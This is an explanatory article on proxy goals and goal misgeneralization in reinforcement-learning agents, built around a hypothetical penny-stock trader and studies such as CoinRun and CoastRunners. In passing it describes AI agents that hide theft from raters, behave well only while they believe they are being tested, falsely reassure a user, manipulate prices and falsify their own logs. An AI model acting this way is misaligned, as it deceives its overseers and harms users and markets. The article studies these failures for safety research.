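# Proxy goals learned from training correlations: the penny-stock trader and related cases

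## How reward training gives an agent a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated market, and a training process scores its behavior with a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent until its behavior earns a lot of reward. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and AI companies use the same family of methods to turn language models into assistants that carry out long tasks.

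An agent's intended goal is what its designers want it to pursue, such as making a profit in the case of a trading agent. But an agent can earn high reward throughout training and still learn to pursue a proxy goal, which is something that merely accompanied reward in the situations it met during training. For example, a trader rewarded for profits on penny stocks may end up steering toward share prices near one dollar. A proxy goal can arise even when the reward correctly expresses what the designers want, because of how training changes an agent.

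### The training loop

Most modern agents are neural networks. A network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. For an agent that plays a video game, the input may be the pixels on the screen and the output a probability for each button. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and changing the parameters changes the policy.

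Training runs in a loop. The agent observes its situation, the policy gives each available action a probability, and the agent picks one action at random according to those probabilities. The environment changes in response. The training process computes a reward, which is often zero, and the agent observes the new situation. This continues until the episode ends, for example when a game is over. The training process then adds up the rewards to get the return, adjusts the parameters, and starts the next episode. A training run may contain millions of episodes.

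In a simple classic method, REINFORCE, the adjustment after an episode is

Δθ = α · G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for a small step size and G for the return. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the agent's action aₜ in situation sₜ at step t. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and they move further in that direction when the return was high. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the effect as raising the probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering that of actions that lead to low ones. Almost all methods that directly optimise a policy build on this result.

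Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode, left or right, and starts with a 50% chance of each. Going right earns a reward of 1 and going left earns 0. If the policy has just one parameter (the log-odds of going right) and the step size is 1, the probability of going right rises to 62% after the agent first goes right and to 71% after the second time. Going left changes nothing here because its return is zero. After enough episodes, the agent goes right nearly every time.

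The formula contains the return, the situations and the actions, but not the rule by which the designers computed the reward. Whether they rewarded going right because a coin was there or because the exit was, the reward is 1 and the parameters change by the same amount. The rule stays in the training program. When training ends, the agent has only a set of parameters that make the rewarded behaviour likely.

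Reward can shape an agent's behavior without the agent wanting reward. This is easy to miss because a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting presumably wants the biscuit. CeSIA's *Goal Misgeneralization*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, uses a different example, taken from an essay by Sam Ringer. Someone tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do, kills the others, and repeats this over many generations. The result is a dog that sits on command, although neither it nor its ancestors ever ate a biscuit or needed to know what one is. The comparison is rough, since REINFORCE adjusts one network in small steps and does not breed a population. An agent could also come to aim at reward itself, especially if it already understands what reward is, as a language model does from the text it was trained on. But the update does not guarantee that outcome, any more than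 it guarantees an aim at coins.

### What it means for a network to have a goal

When researchers say that a trained network has a goal, they usually mean that its actions are well predicted by supposing that it aims at something. Nobody can open the network and find a line that reads "maximise profit". The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance. Someone who plays against a chess program and assumes that it is trying to win will predict its moves far better than someone who tries to work them out from the circuitry.

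MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their simplest example, cheese is placed to the left or right of a mouse with equal chance, and two forecasters predict which way the mouse will go. The ignorant forecaster gives each direction 50%. The other assumes the mouse is trying to get the cheese, and can choose whatever level of skill fits the mouse best. Each forecaster's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the mouse made, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and worse ones score below 0.

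For a mouse that heads toward the cheese 80% of the time, the ignorant forecaster scores −0.69 and the cheese-based one −0.50. The difference, 0.19, measures how strongly the mouse is directed at the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the most that a single two-way choice allows, and a mouse that moves at random gets 0. So having a goal is a matter of degree, and a clumsy agent can have one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts the mouse's moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving such cases a minus sign would fix this.

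The score depends on how the mouse moves, not on what is inside it. A mouse that plans a route using an internal map of its surroundings gets the same score as one that turns toward the smell by reflex, if both make the same movements. An agent can therefore have a goal in the behavioural sense without containing a written objective.

Some researchers think this is too weak a basis for saying that an agent has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score of this kind indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Defenders of the intentional stance could accept most of that. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes the stance, there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only better and worse descriptions of it.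 Someone deciding whether to deploy a trading agent in a new market mostly needs a description that predicts its actions. The objection is stronger when two different goals fit the agent's record equally well, because fit then gives no reason to prefer one prediction to the other.

Real agents seldom fit a single goal perfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, could reach a goal square in small grid mazes. The researchers gave the model written instructions and did not train it on the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in about 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and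 three quarters of its non-optimal steps led toward the key. Assuming that the model aims at the goal square predicts nearly everything it did, and adding that it is somewhat drawn to keys predicts a good part of the rest.

In the same experiment, Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the maze with the rough positions of the agent and the goal. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute goals to an agent, since it may fail because it lacks skill, or behave well while pursuing some other goal. They also write that there is not yet an established method for attributing goals reliably.

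### The dog that watched its owner's lips

CeSIA's chapter uses the dog example again, this time to show how a learner can pick up the wrong thing. An owner teaches a dog to sit by saying "sit" and rewarding it when it obeys. The owner always faces the dog, so whenever the dog hears the word, it also sees the owner's lips move. Soon the dog sits every time, and the owner concludes that it knows the word. But when the owner says "sit" with their back turned, the dog wanders off, because it has learned to sit when it sees the lips move.

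An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often each occurs. The dog's consists of face-to-face lessons with the owner, in which voice and lips always came together. When the owner turns away, the dog faces a distribution shift, which is a change in the situations or their frequencies between training and use. Familiar situations in new proportions also count as a shift. An agent can cause a shift through its own actions. CeSIA gives the example of a recommendation system that changes people's tastes by repeatedly showing them a certain kind of content, and then faces users who differ from those it learned from.

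The movement of the lips is a proxy feature, an observable feature that went together with reward in training. During the lessons it predicted the biscuit exactly as well as the word did. It became a bad guide only after the shift, when the movement and the word no longer occurred together. An ordinary lesson contains many other possible proxies, such as the owner's posture or a hand moving toward a pocket.

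A dog that follows the word and a dog that follows the lips earn the same number of biscuits, so the reward cannot explain why the dog settles on the lips. The explanation must lie in the learner's inductive bias, which is the tendency of a model and its training method to learn some solutions before others that fit the data equally well. If a dog notices movement more readily than it picks out a speech sound, it will learn to follow the lips first, and once that earns every biscuit it has little reason to learn anything more. Neural networks also have inductive biases. Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first experiments to demonstrate proxy goals in trained agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they expect inductive biases to matter most in determining whether an agent learns a proxy, because complex environments nearly always offer one.

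The lip-watching dog is an illustration, and real dogs do not seem to rely on lip movements in quite that way. In *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words*, Higaki, Faragó and colleagues (2025) tested 17 dogs on commands they knew well. The owner either spoke the command or played a recording of it through a loudspeaker or a "talking button" for pets. In some of the playback trials, the owner also mouthed the word in time with the recording. The mouthing made no significant difference with either device. No trial paired moving lips with silence, so the experiment cannot show what a dog with a different training history would do, but it gives no support to the idea that ordinary dogs rely on lip movements.

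The dogs had nonetheless learned something narrower than their owners might suppose. They obeyed almost perfectly when the owner spoke, less often when the loudspeaker played the owner's voice, and least often when the sound came from the button, which loses much of the low end of the voice and most of what lies above 5,000 hertz. To a person, the recording is plainly the same word. Dogs also respond to other differences that people hardly notice. *Factors affecting response of dogs to obedience instruction* used film of 56 handlers giving the command "sit" and found that obedience was lower when the handler had said something else just before it. Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, is the famous case of an animal that really did follow a person's body. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, involuntary movements that his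 trainer didn't know he was making.

An artificial agent may keep its skills when conditions differ from those in training, but use them to pursue the proxy instead of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

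Examining an agent's training record more closely can't show which of two goals it learned if both goals earned the same reward throughout training. If a lamp is beside the cheese whenever the mouse is in training, going to the cheese and going to the lamp always require the same move and earn the same reward. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that never errs scores 0.69 for both goals. A million more episodes of the same kind would not break the tie or show what the mouse would do if someone moved the lamp.

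## The penny-stock trader worked through

The penny-stock trader is a thought experiment about an agent that learns to make money but ends up with a different goal. Its designers train it to trade shares that cost less than a dollar. In the United States, "penny stock" usually means any share under five dollars, but the example needs the lower limit. The agent's reward for each trade is the profit, and the most profitable trades often end with the share at about $1.00. The agent does very well. When the designers move it to a market where shares cost around a hundred dollars, it buys shares that it expects to collapse, because their prices will move closer to a dollar.

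It is uncertain who first used the penny-stock example. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, has a similar example about a small business, but penny stocks don't come up in her 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast. In 80,000 Hours' summary of her example, designers train an agent to run a company and measure its success by the bank balance. During training, the agent might try stealing money and covering up the theft. If nobody notices, its raters score it as unusually successful, and training strengthens the habit. If they notice only some of the time, the agent may learn to steal only where they are unlikely to look.

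The problem in Cotra's example is reward misspecification, since the reward reinforces theft as readily as honest sales. *The Losing Winner*, a case study of a language model that traded in a simulated market, describes a milder instance, in which the designers rewarded correct predictions and the agent predicted better than the baseline but earned less. Better auditing might rescue Cotra's business, but an audit of the penny-stock trader would find nothing wrong, because its designers wanted profit, rewarded it, and got it throughout training.

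### Why good trades would end near a dollar

The market's price limit is enough to create the correlation. Suppose the agent may hold only shares priced below a dollar, so it has to sell a share as soon as it reaches $1.00. Then no trade can end above $1.00, and among shares bought at 80 cents, the ones that reach the limit earn the most. A seven-dollar limit would likewise link profit with a price of seven dollars.

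Real markets may add to the effect. Many people who own a share at 80 cents choose a round price to sell at and leave a standing order at exactly $1.00. When the price gets there, those orders meet the demand and the rise often stalls, which is partly why prices in many markets cluster at round values. A share that climbs from 80 cents is therefore more likely to stop at $1.00 than at $1.03, even if the agent is free to hold it for longer.

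Nasdaq, one of the two main American stock exchanges, also requires its listed companies to keep their share price at $1 or more. Under the rules in force in 2025, a company whose shares closed below $1 for 30 business days in a row received a warning. It then usually had 180 days to get its closing price back to $1 or more for at least ten business days in a row. If it failed, it could lose its listing, which would make its shares harder to sell. Managers therefore have a strong reason to get the price back over $1, and traders who expect them to succeed may buy early.

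But the Nasdaq rule supports the thought experiment less than it seems to, because companies often meet it with a reverse split, which merges, say, every ten shares into one. The price rises tenfold, which can lift it above a dollar without earning anybody a profit.

### Three goals that fit the same record

To compare goals exactly, suppose the agent has $1,000, must put all of it into one stock, and sells that stock later. It cannot bet on a price falling. It knows in advance what every stock will sell for. No real trader forecasts perfectly, but the assumption means that any bad trade must come from the agent's goal.

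Three hypothetical agents have different goals. The profit-seeker wants to make as much money as possible, as the designers intended. The dollar-seeker wants the final price to be as close as possible to $1. The round-number seeker wants the final price to be exactly $1, $10, $100 or a higher power of ten.

In training, the agents choose between shares A, B and C, which all cost $0.80, so $1,000 buys 1,250 shares of any of them. A ends at $1.00, which turns the $1,000 into $1,250. In the new market, the agents choose between shares X, Y and Z.

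| Share | Bought at | Sold at | Profit on $1,000 | Who buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.80 | $1.00 | +$250 | All three agents |
| B | $0.80 | $0.84 | +$50 | Nobody |
| C | $0.80 | $0.72 | −$100 | Nobody |
| X | $100 | $112 | +$120 | Profit-seeker |
| Y | $40 | $20 | −$500 | Dollar-seeker |
| Z | $98 | $100 | +$20.41 | Round-number seeker |

In training, A has the highest profit and also ends at exactly one dollar, which is a power of ten. All three agents buy A and earn the same reward, so their records are identical.

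In the new market, Y ends $19 away from a dollar, Z $99 away and X $111 away. The dollar-seeker buys Y and loses half its money. It knew it would, and it picked the best share for its goal as skilfully as before. The round-number seeker is harder to spot because it makes a profit of about $20, and someone looking only at its account might conclude that it had become a slightly worse trader.

Many other goals fit the training record too. An agent that wants the highest final price would have bought A in training, and in the new market it buys X, as the profit-seeker does. Only a different choice would distinguish the two agents, such as one that included a share falling from $200 to $190. The agent that wants the highest final price would buy that share and lose $50. "Round number" is also vague. An agent that wants the final price to be a whole number of dollars has no preference between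 X, Y and Z, because all three end at whole-dollar prices.

An agent may also have a mixture of goals, like the language model in the maze experiment that headed for the exit but was somewhat drawn to keys. Suppose a trader gives each share the score

score = profit − k × (distance of the final price from $1)

Let k be the number of dollars of profit that the trader would give up to bring the final price one dollar closer to $1. If k is zero, the trader cares only about profit. In training it buys A for any non-negative k, because A has both the highest profit and the final price closest to $1. In the new market X scores 120 − 111k and Y scores −500 − 19k. These are equal when 92k = 620, so the trader buys X if k is below about 6.74 and Y if k is above it. The designers can't tell from the choice between A, B and C whether their agent's k is above or below that value.

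### Whether a real trader would learn this

The arithmetic proves that a flawless training record is compatible with a goal that loses money elsewhere. It doesn't show how often training produces such an agent, because the example assigns goals to its traders instead of training them. There are good reasons to think a pure dollar-seeker would be rare.

The example depends on A, B and C costing the same. When shares cost the same and none can end above a dollar, ranking them by profit gives the same order as ranking them by closeness to a dollar. When purchase prices differ, the two rankings can differ too. Buying $1,000 of shares at $0.95 that end at $0.99 earns about $42, whereas buying $1,000 of shares at $0.40 that end at $0.80 earns $1,000. The dollar-seeker prefers the first trade and forgoes $958. A real penny-stock market would offer choices like this constantly, and each would lead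 training to favor the profit-seeker over the dollar-seeker. A pure dollar-seeker could survive training only if such choices were very rare, perhaps because the designers let it buy only shares that cost around 80 cents.

A trader with mixed goals could survive training much more easily. Given the same two trades, it picks the $1,000 profit for any k below about 5,000, so training on them would rule out only an extreme attraction to the dollar. A trader with a k of 7, for example, never gives up more than $7 of profit on a training trade, because penny stocks never end more than a dollar apart, and it usually gives up nothing. Losses that small are easy to miss among gains of $250. But in the new market, where distances from a dollar are tens of dollars instead of a few cents, the same attraction leads the trader to buy Y and finish $620 worse off than it would have with X.

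Designers can also rule out this goal by limiting what the agent sees. Many trading systems receive percentage changes in price instead of prices. An agent that sees only percentages cannot tell a one-dollar share from a hundred-dollar one, so it cannot aim for a one-dollar price. It could still learn another proxy, such as a pattern of price changes that happened to precede gains in the training years.

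In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra herself is sceptical of purely conceptual arguments about what goals an AI might have, and thinks they are mainly useful for suggesting experiments. That seems the right use for the penny-stock trader. An experiment based on it has to let two goals earn the same reward in training, then offer the agent a choice where those goals lead to different actions.

### Splits, currencies and large traders

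A reverse split can make the goals lead to different trades even if the agent never moves to a more expensive market. Suppose a share costs $0.10, and the agent buys 10,000 of them for $1,000. The company then merges every ten shares into one, so the agent holds 1,000 shares at $1.00 each, still worth $1,000. Another share rises from $0.10 to $0.13 over the same period, which would have earned $300 on the same $1,000. The profit-seeker buys the share that rises, while the dollar-seeker and the round-number seeker both buy the one that splits.

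Struggling companies often use reverse splits, so a record of penny-stock trading should contain many of them. But the agent may not see them in its training data, because suppliers of historical prices usually adjust old prices for later splits to keep a sudden tenfold jump out of the charts. In the adjusted data, the ten-cent share appears to have cost a dollar both before and after the split. An agent trained on this data might not see a reverse split until it began trading with real money.

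Changing the currency shows that "close to $1" can describe more than one goal. Suppose a dollar is worth 150 yen, and the designers show the agent the prices of A, B and C in yen. Each share now costs ¥120, and they end at ¥150, ¥126 and ¥108. The companies and the investors' gains are unchanged. An agent that wants shares worth one American dollar still buys A, but an agent that wants the number on its screen to be close to 1 buys C and loses $100 on the same set of shares that it handled perfectly in training. Every training price was in dollars, so the training record doesn't show which of these goals the agent has.

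So far the agent has chosen among prices that other people set. But a large trader can change prices, especially in small companies whose shares few people trade. Suppose the price rises by one cent for every 1,000 shares the agent buys and falls by one cent for every 1,000 it sells. To raise the price from $0.80 to $1.00, the agent must buy 20,000 shares at an average of $0.90, for $18,000. At the new price the shares appear to be worth $20,000, but selling them pushes the price back down to $0.80, so the agent receives only the $18,000 it paid.

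The profit-seeker has no reason to do this if its reward counts only money from completed sales. If the reward also counted the apparent value of shares it still held, the manoeuvre would add $2,000 to its reward without making any money, and the designers would have misspecified the reward. The dollar-seeker has a reason to do it under either reward. It buys until the price reaches a dollar, then keeps the shares to hold the price there. If it could also sell borrowed shares, it would have a reason to drive the price of hundred-dollar shares down toward a dollar, at the expense of everyone who had invested in those companies.

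The agent's goal is the same when it is a large trader as when it was a small one, but it can now bring about the prices it previously had to look for. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra describes the most worrying kind of distribution shift, and the hardest to deal with, as one where an agent keeps the same goals but realises that new means are available, possibly violent or deceptive ones. Buying up shares is a milder example, though regulators would probably call it market manipulation.

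### Wanting a cue and believing in it

A trader might also chase one-dollar prices because it wants profit and mistakenly believes that shares heading for a dollar are the best way to get it. Its training record could be the same as that of a trader that wants the dollar price for its own sake. To tell them apart, the designers can inform both traders that a price heading for a dollar no longer predicts profit.

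This test requires dropping the assumption of perfect forecasts, because a trader that knew every profit in advance would not need a cue. Suppose both traders can see only which 80-cent shares are climbing toward a dollar and which are steady. In training, the climbing shares earned $250 on average and the steady ones $50. Then the exchange announces that from tomorrow it will take 30% of the proceeds of any sale around a dollar. Both traders read the announcement and believe it. A sale that used to bring in $1,250 will now bring in $875, so the $250 profit becomes a $125 loss.

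The trader that used the cue to find profits switches to steady shares after the announcement, while the trader that wants the cue itself keeps buying climbing ones. This second trader may understand the announcement perfectly and could report that it expects to lose $125. More information about profits would not help, because it was never using the cue to find them, so its designers would have to change what it wants.

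The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses a test of the same form to define an agent that aims at reward itself. Such an agent reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. If its task is to eat pizza, it would take the reward and leave the pizza. Designers could test the trader the same way, by offering it a choice between a trade that adds 250 to its recorded reward but nothing to its account and one that makes real money but leaves the reward unchanged.

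People often still want a cue after learning that it no longer serves its original purpose. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave several examples in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. A taste for sweet things once helped people survive and have children, and now they make artificial sweeteners just to satisfy that taste. Wiblin imagined evolution as an engineer complaining that birth control defeats the purpose of sex. People would understand the complaint and keep using birth control. Harms expects that an AI trained on thumbs-up ratings could likewise understand exactly what its raters had wanted and still care about the thumbs-ups.

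These cases make it credible that an intelligent agent could want a cue while knowing where the want came from. They are weaker evidence about what will happen to AI systems. Evolution adjusts a species over many generations, whereas a company can retrain an agent within weeks of noticing a problem. People also respond to such knowledge more than the birth-control example suggests. Someone who learns that sugar is ruining their teeth may well eat less of it, because they want healthy teeth as well as sweet food. They resemble the trader with mixed goals, which gives up its cue once following it costs it enough.

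The announcement test works only on an agent that can take in the announcement. A simple trading agent that receives only prices would keep buying the climbing shares whatever the exchange had announced, at least until further training included the fee. Cotra recalled a Google DeepMind experiment with a similarly simple agent, trained in a game with plenty of apples and few swords. The agent kept hoarding swords in a new setting where apples were scarce. She described this as a habit the agent applied blindly, and thought that including the new setting in training would have solved it.

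A trader built on a language model could read the announcement, but it might also recognise it as a test. Cotra points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a model which understands its situation well enough can pass a safety test whether or not it has the tendency the test is meant to detect. A trader whose goal was one-dollar prices could buy steady shares while it thought its designers were watching, so that they would not change its goal.

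## What counts as a proxy goal

A proxy goal fits an agent's behaviour in training about as well as the intended goal does, but would lead to different actions in some situations outside training. These situations are distinguishing cases, and the penny-stock trader's choice between shares X, Y and Z is one example.

### The definition in symbols

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization in terms of the reward that the designers use in training. This reward is a function R: S × A × S → ℝ, which takes a situation, the agent's action and the resulting situation, and returns a number. Training pushes the agent to maximise R, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now scores poorly on R because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′.

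Here R expresses the intended goal and R′ the proxy goal. R′ only describes what the agent does. For the dollar-seeking trader, R is the profit and R′ could be the negative of the distance between the final price and $1. In the new market the trader picks share Y, which has the highest available R′ but an R of −$500.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that survive the change, because an agent trained in a narrow environment tends to memorise sequences of actions that work only there. Second, some R′ must correlate with R in training but be much less correlated, or even negatively correlated, with it afterwards. The correlation in training is necessary because the agent earned a lot of R there, so whatever it pursues must have correlated with R.

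The two conditions make the failure possible, but an agent that meets both may still learn the intended goal. The correlation does not have to be perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that a proxy goal can survive training that includes cases where the two goals differ, if those cases are rare enough.

The phrase "appears to optimise" needs a definition of its own, and Langosco and colleagues take one from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. A device is a system that is best described by a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "go up when there is a wall ahead". An agent, in this narrower sense, is best described by what it optimises. To decide between the descriptions, one takes the path τ that the system followed and asks how probable each makes it:

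P_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | R) · prior(R)

P_device(τ) = Σ_d P(τ | d) · prior(d)

For each goal R the system might have, the first line takes the probability that something pursuing R would take this path, weights it by how plausible R was beforehand, and adds up the results. The second line does the same for each rule d. Under the formal definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward after the shift and P_agent is on average larger than P_device.

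Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were the reachable squares. The numbers below are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better description.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Heads for the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
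| Wanders at random unless it hits a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The method correctly classifies the system that heads for the old place as an agent with the wrong goal, and the wanderer as a device. But the researchers generated all four kinds of path by rule, so the test shows only that the formula sorts clear cases. Nobody could list every goal that a stock trader might have, and the researchers say that choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments.

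*Discovering Agents* (2022) criticises Orseau and colleagues' definition for its results in simple settings with few possible behaviours, and instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody swapped the effects of a trader's buy and sell buttons, a trader with a goal would learn to press the other button, but one that followed a fixed sequence of presses would not change.

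### A definition that also asks what the agent could do

In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, including ones trained without reward. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, gets it to do the task well faster than learning it from scratch would. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one.

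Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model still be capable of the intended goal. This is stricter than anything in Langosco and colleagues' definition, so the two can classify the same agent differently. In the game CoinRun, agents trained to fetch a coin learned to run to the right instead. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied such an agent and found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin. The agent ran capably toward the wrong place, which is enough to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Whether it meets Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how quickly extra training would teach it to notice coins and go to them. Shah and colleagues give no number for "quickly" and describe their account of capability as provisional.

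The definitions agree on the penny-stock trader. The dollar-seeker in the worked example knew what every share would sell for, so it had everything it needed to make a profit.

### Failures that look similar

In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently toward any goal after a shift. Shah and colleagues produced both this and goal misgeneralization in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world full of obstacles, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it steered around the obstacles as well as before but kept following the partner, even though it was penalized repeatedly.

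One can tell these failures apart by looking for a non-trivial task that the agent still does nearly as well as possible. The agent with the bad partner was still very good at following. The agent with the upside-down view was good only at staying where it was. The task must be non-trivial because any stuck agent does that perfectly. The agent with the bad partner also scored worse, with a total reward well below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1 in this world.

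Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward itself, which favors behavior the designers did not want. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming this would teach it to race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

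The training reward that a bad behaviour earns shows whether the reward or the agent's goal was wrong. The boat's circling earned a great deal, so the reward was wrong. The dollar-seeking trader's purchase of Y earns −$500, so the reward was right and the agent's goal was wrong. Shah and colleagues draw the same distinction using three objectives, which they call the designers' wishes, the blueprint (the reward the designers actually use) and the behaviour. In reward misspecification the blueprint differs from the wishes, and in goal misgeneralization the behaviour differs from the blueprint.

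The word "proxy" can refer to part of the reward or to a goal in the agent. OpenAI's post uses it in the first sense when it says that designers often use imperfect but easily measured proxies, like the game score. A proxy goal is in the agent. One system can have both problems. If the game's makers stopped awarding points for targets and the boat kept circling the lagoon, it would have acquired hitting targets as a goal of its own, in addition to the fault in its original reward.

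An agent with the intended goal can also fail because of a mistaken belief. The way to distinguish this from a proxy goal is to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes, as when the exchange announced a fee on sales near a dollar. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when that meant booking restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. A system that had merely been wrong about her wishes would now arrange the call. The imagined system wants meetings in restaurants, so it argues with her and falsely assures her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

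Testing whether an agent pursues reward itself requires a situation where reward and the suspected proxy diverge and the agent can see the reward. The sphere experiment met both conditions. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so if it had been pursuing reward, it would have had reason to leave the bad partner and explore. It stayed and received more penalties, which is good evidence that it was not pursuing reward. This is weaker evidence against a mistaken belief about the partner, because partners in training had always known the right order, and the agent may never have learned that a penalty could mean its partner was wrong.

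Whether pursuit of reward counts as a proxy goal depends on what R, the reward, stands for. Suppose a trader alters its own log to show a huge profit. If R is the number in the log, the trader has earned a lot of R, and its goal is not a proxy. If R is the money actually made, the trader has earned none, and the log entry is a proxy that no longer matches R. In practice, this trader would stop seeking one-dollar prices as soon as they stopped raising the number in the log, whereas a trader whose goal is one-dollar prices would keep seeking them.

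An agent may also react to a proxy feature without having a proxy goal. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical ones by running Python code. In training, the factual questions came with a pair of formatting tags unrelated to their content. When the researchers added the same tags to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool, although the task needed code. That alone doesn't show that the agent was trying to achieve anything by searching. Blocking the search tool might settle the question, because an agent that wanted to search would look for another way onto the web, while one acting from habit would not.

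### What has gone wrong with trading agents

There appears to be no published case of a trading agent with a true proxy goal. Several studies describe trading agents that failed or misbehaved in other ways.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *FineFT*, studied how trading agents handle market conditions they never saw in training. The agents traded cryptocurrency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a coin at a set price on a later date. They used fivefold leverage, so a 10% move in the wrong direction could cost them about half their money. For each of four coins, the researchers trained the systems on one year of prices, adjusted them on the next six months and tested them on the six months after that. They compared their own system, FineFT, with 12 others, most trained by reinforcement learning.

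FineFT gained 84% on the coin BNB in a test period when the market was falling, while 11 of the 12 other systems lost between 50% and 83% of their capital. Three of those 11 lost exactly 64.79%, which suggests that they took and held much the same position. FineFT contains several learners that specialise in different kinds of market, and separate networks that detect whether recent conditions resemble any of those kinds. If they don't, FineFT switches to a cautious rule that opens no new positions and closes the current one once it has fallen by more than 5%. This caution limited its gains on another coin, DOT, where it made 18% while one of its rivals made 220%.

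The losses on BNB look most like capability failures. Qin and colleagues attribute them to reinforcement learning's tendency to fit its training data too closely, and do not identify any goal that the losing agents kept pursuing well. FineFT's results on Bitcoin got worse when they switched off its cautious rule, which supports the view that unfamiliar conditions contributed to the losses. But a good trader can also lose money when the market moves against it, and the study does not rule out a proxy goal. An agent that simply keeps holding a coin behaves like one that has the goal of owning it, and nobody tested these agents with a choice that the two would make differently.

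*The Losing Winner* describes a case of reward misspecification in which a language model got better at predicting Bitcoin but earned less. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict from daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators whether the market would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the size of the price move. For example, a trader might call nine days correctly, gain 1% on each, and then miss a 15% fall on the tenth. That trader would score nine out of ten but lose 7% of their money. A trader who called only the tenth day correctly and stayed out of the market on the others would score one and lose nothing. The model learned to do what was rewarded, so the mistake was in using correct predictions as a stand-in for profit.

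The third case involves market manipulation. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market with one asset. The agent had to begin and end each 21-step episode with no holdings, so it could not profit just because the price rose. After 500 episodes, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one.

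In the earlier example of a trader that pushed a share up to a dollar, selling undid exactly what buying had done, and the trader gained nothing. In this market, large trades move the price hardly more than small ones. A trade of v units shifts it permanently by 0.0001 × v^0.1, so a trade 20 times as large moves it only 1.35 times as far. Many small purchases therefore raise the price a good deal, and the trader can sell the whole lot at once before its own sale has pushed the price down. What limits the trick is a second cost, which worsens the price of each trade by 0.0003 × v. For a trader that buys a units at each of 20 steps and then sells 20a, the expected profit is

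0.021 × a^1.1 − 0.126 × a²

If a is 1, the trader loses about 0.105. If a is 0.07, it gains about 0.0005.

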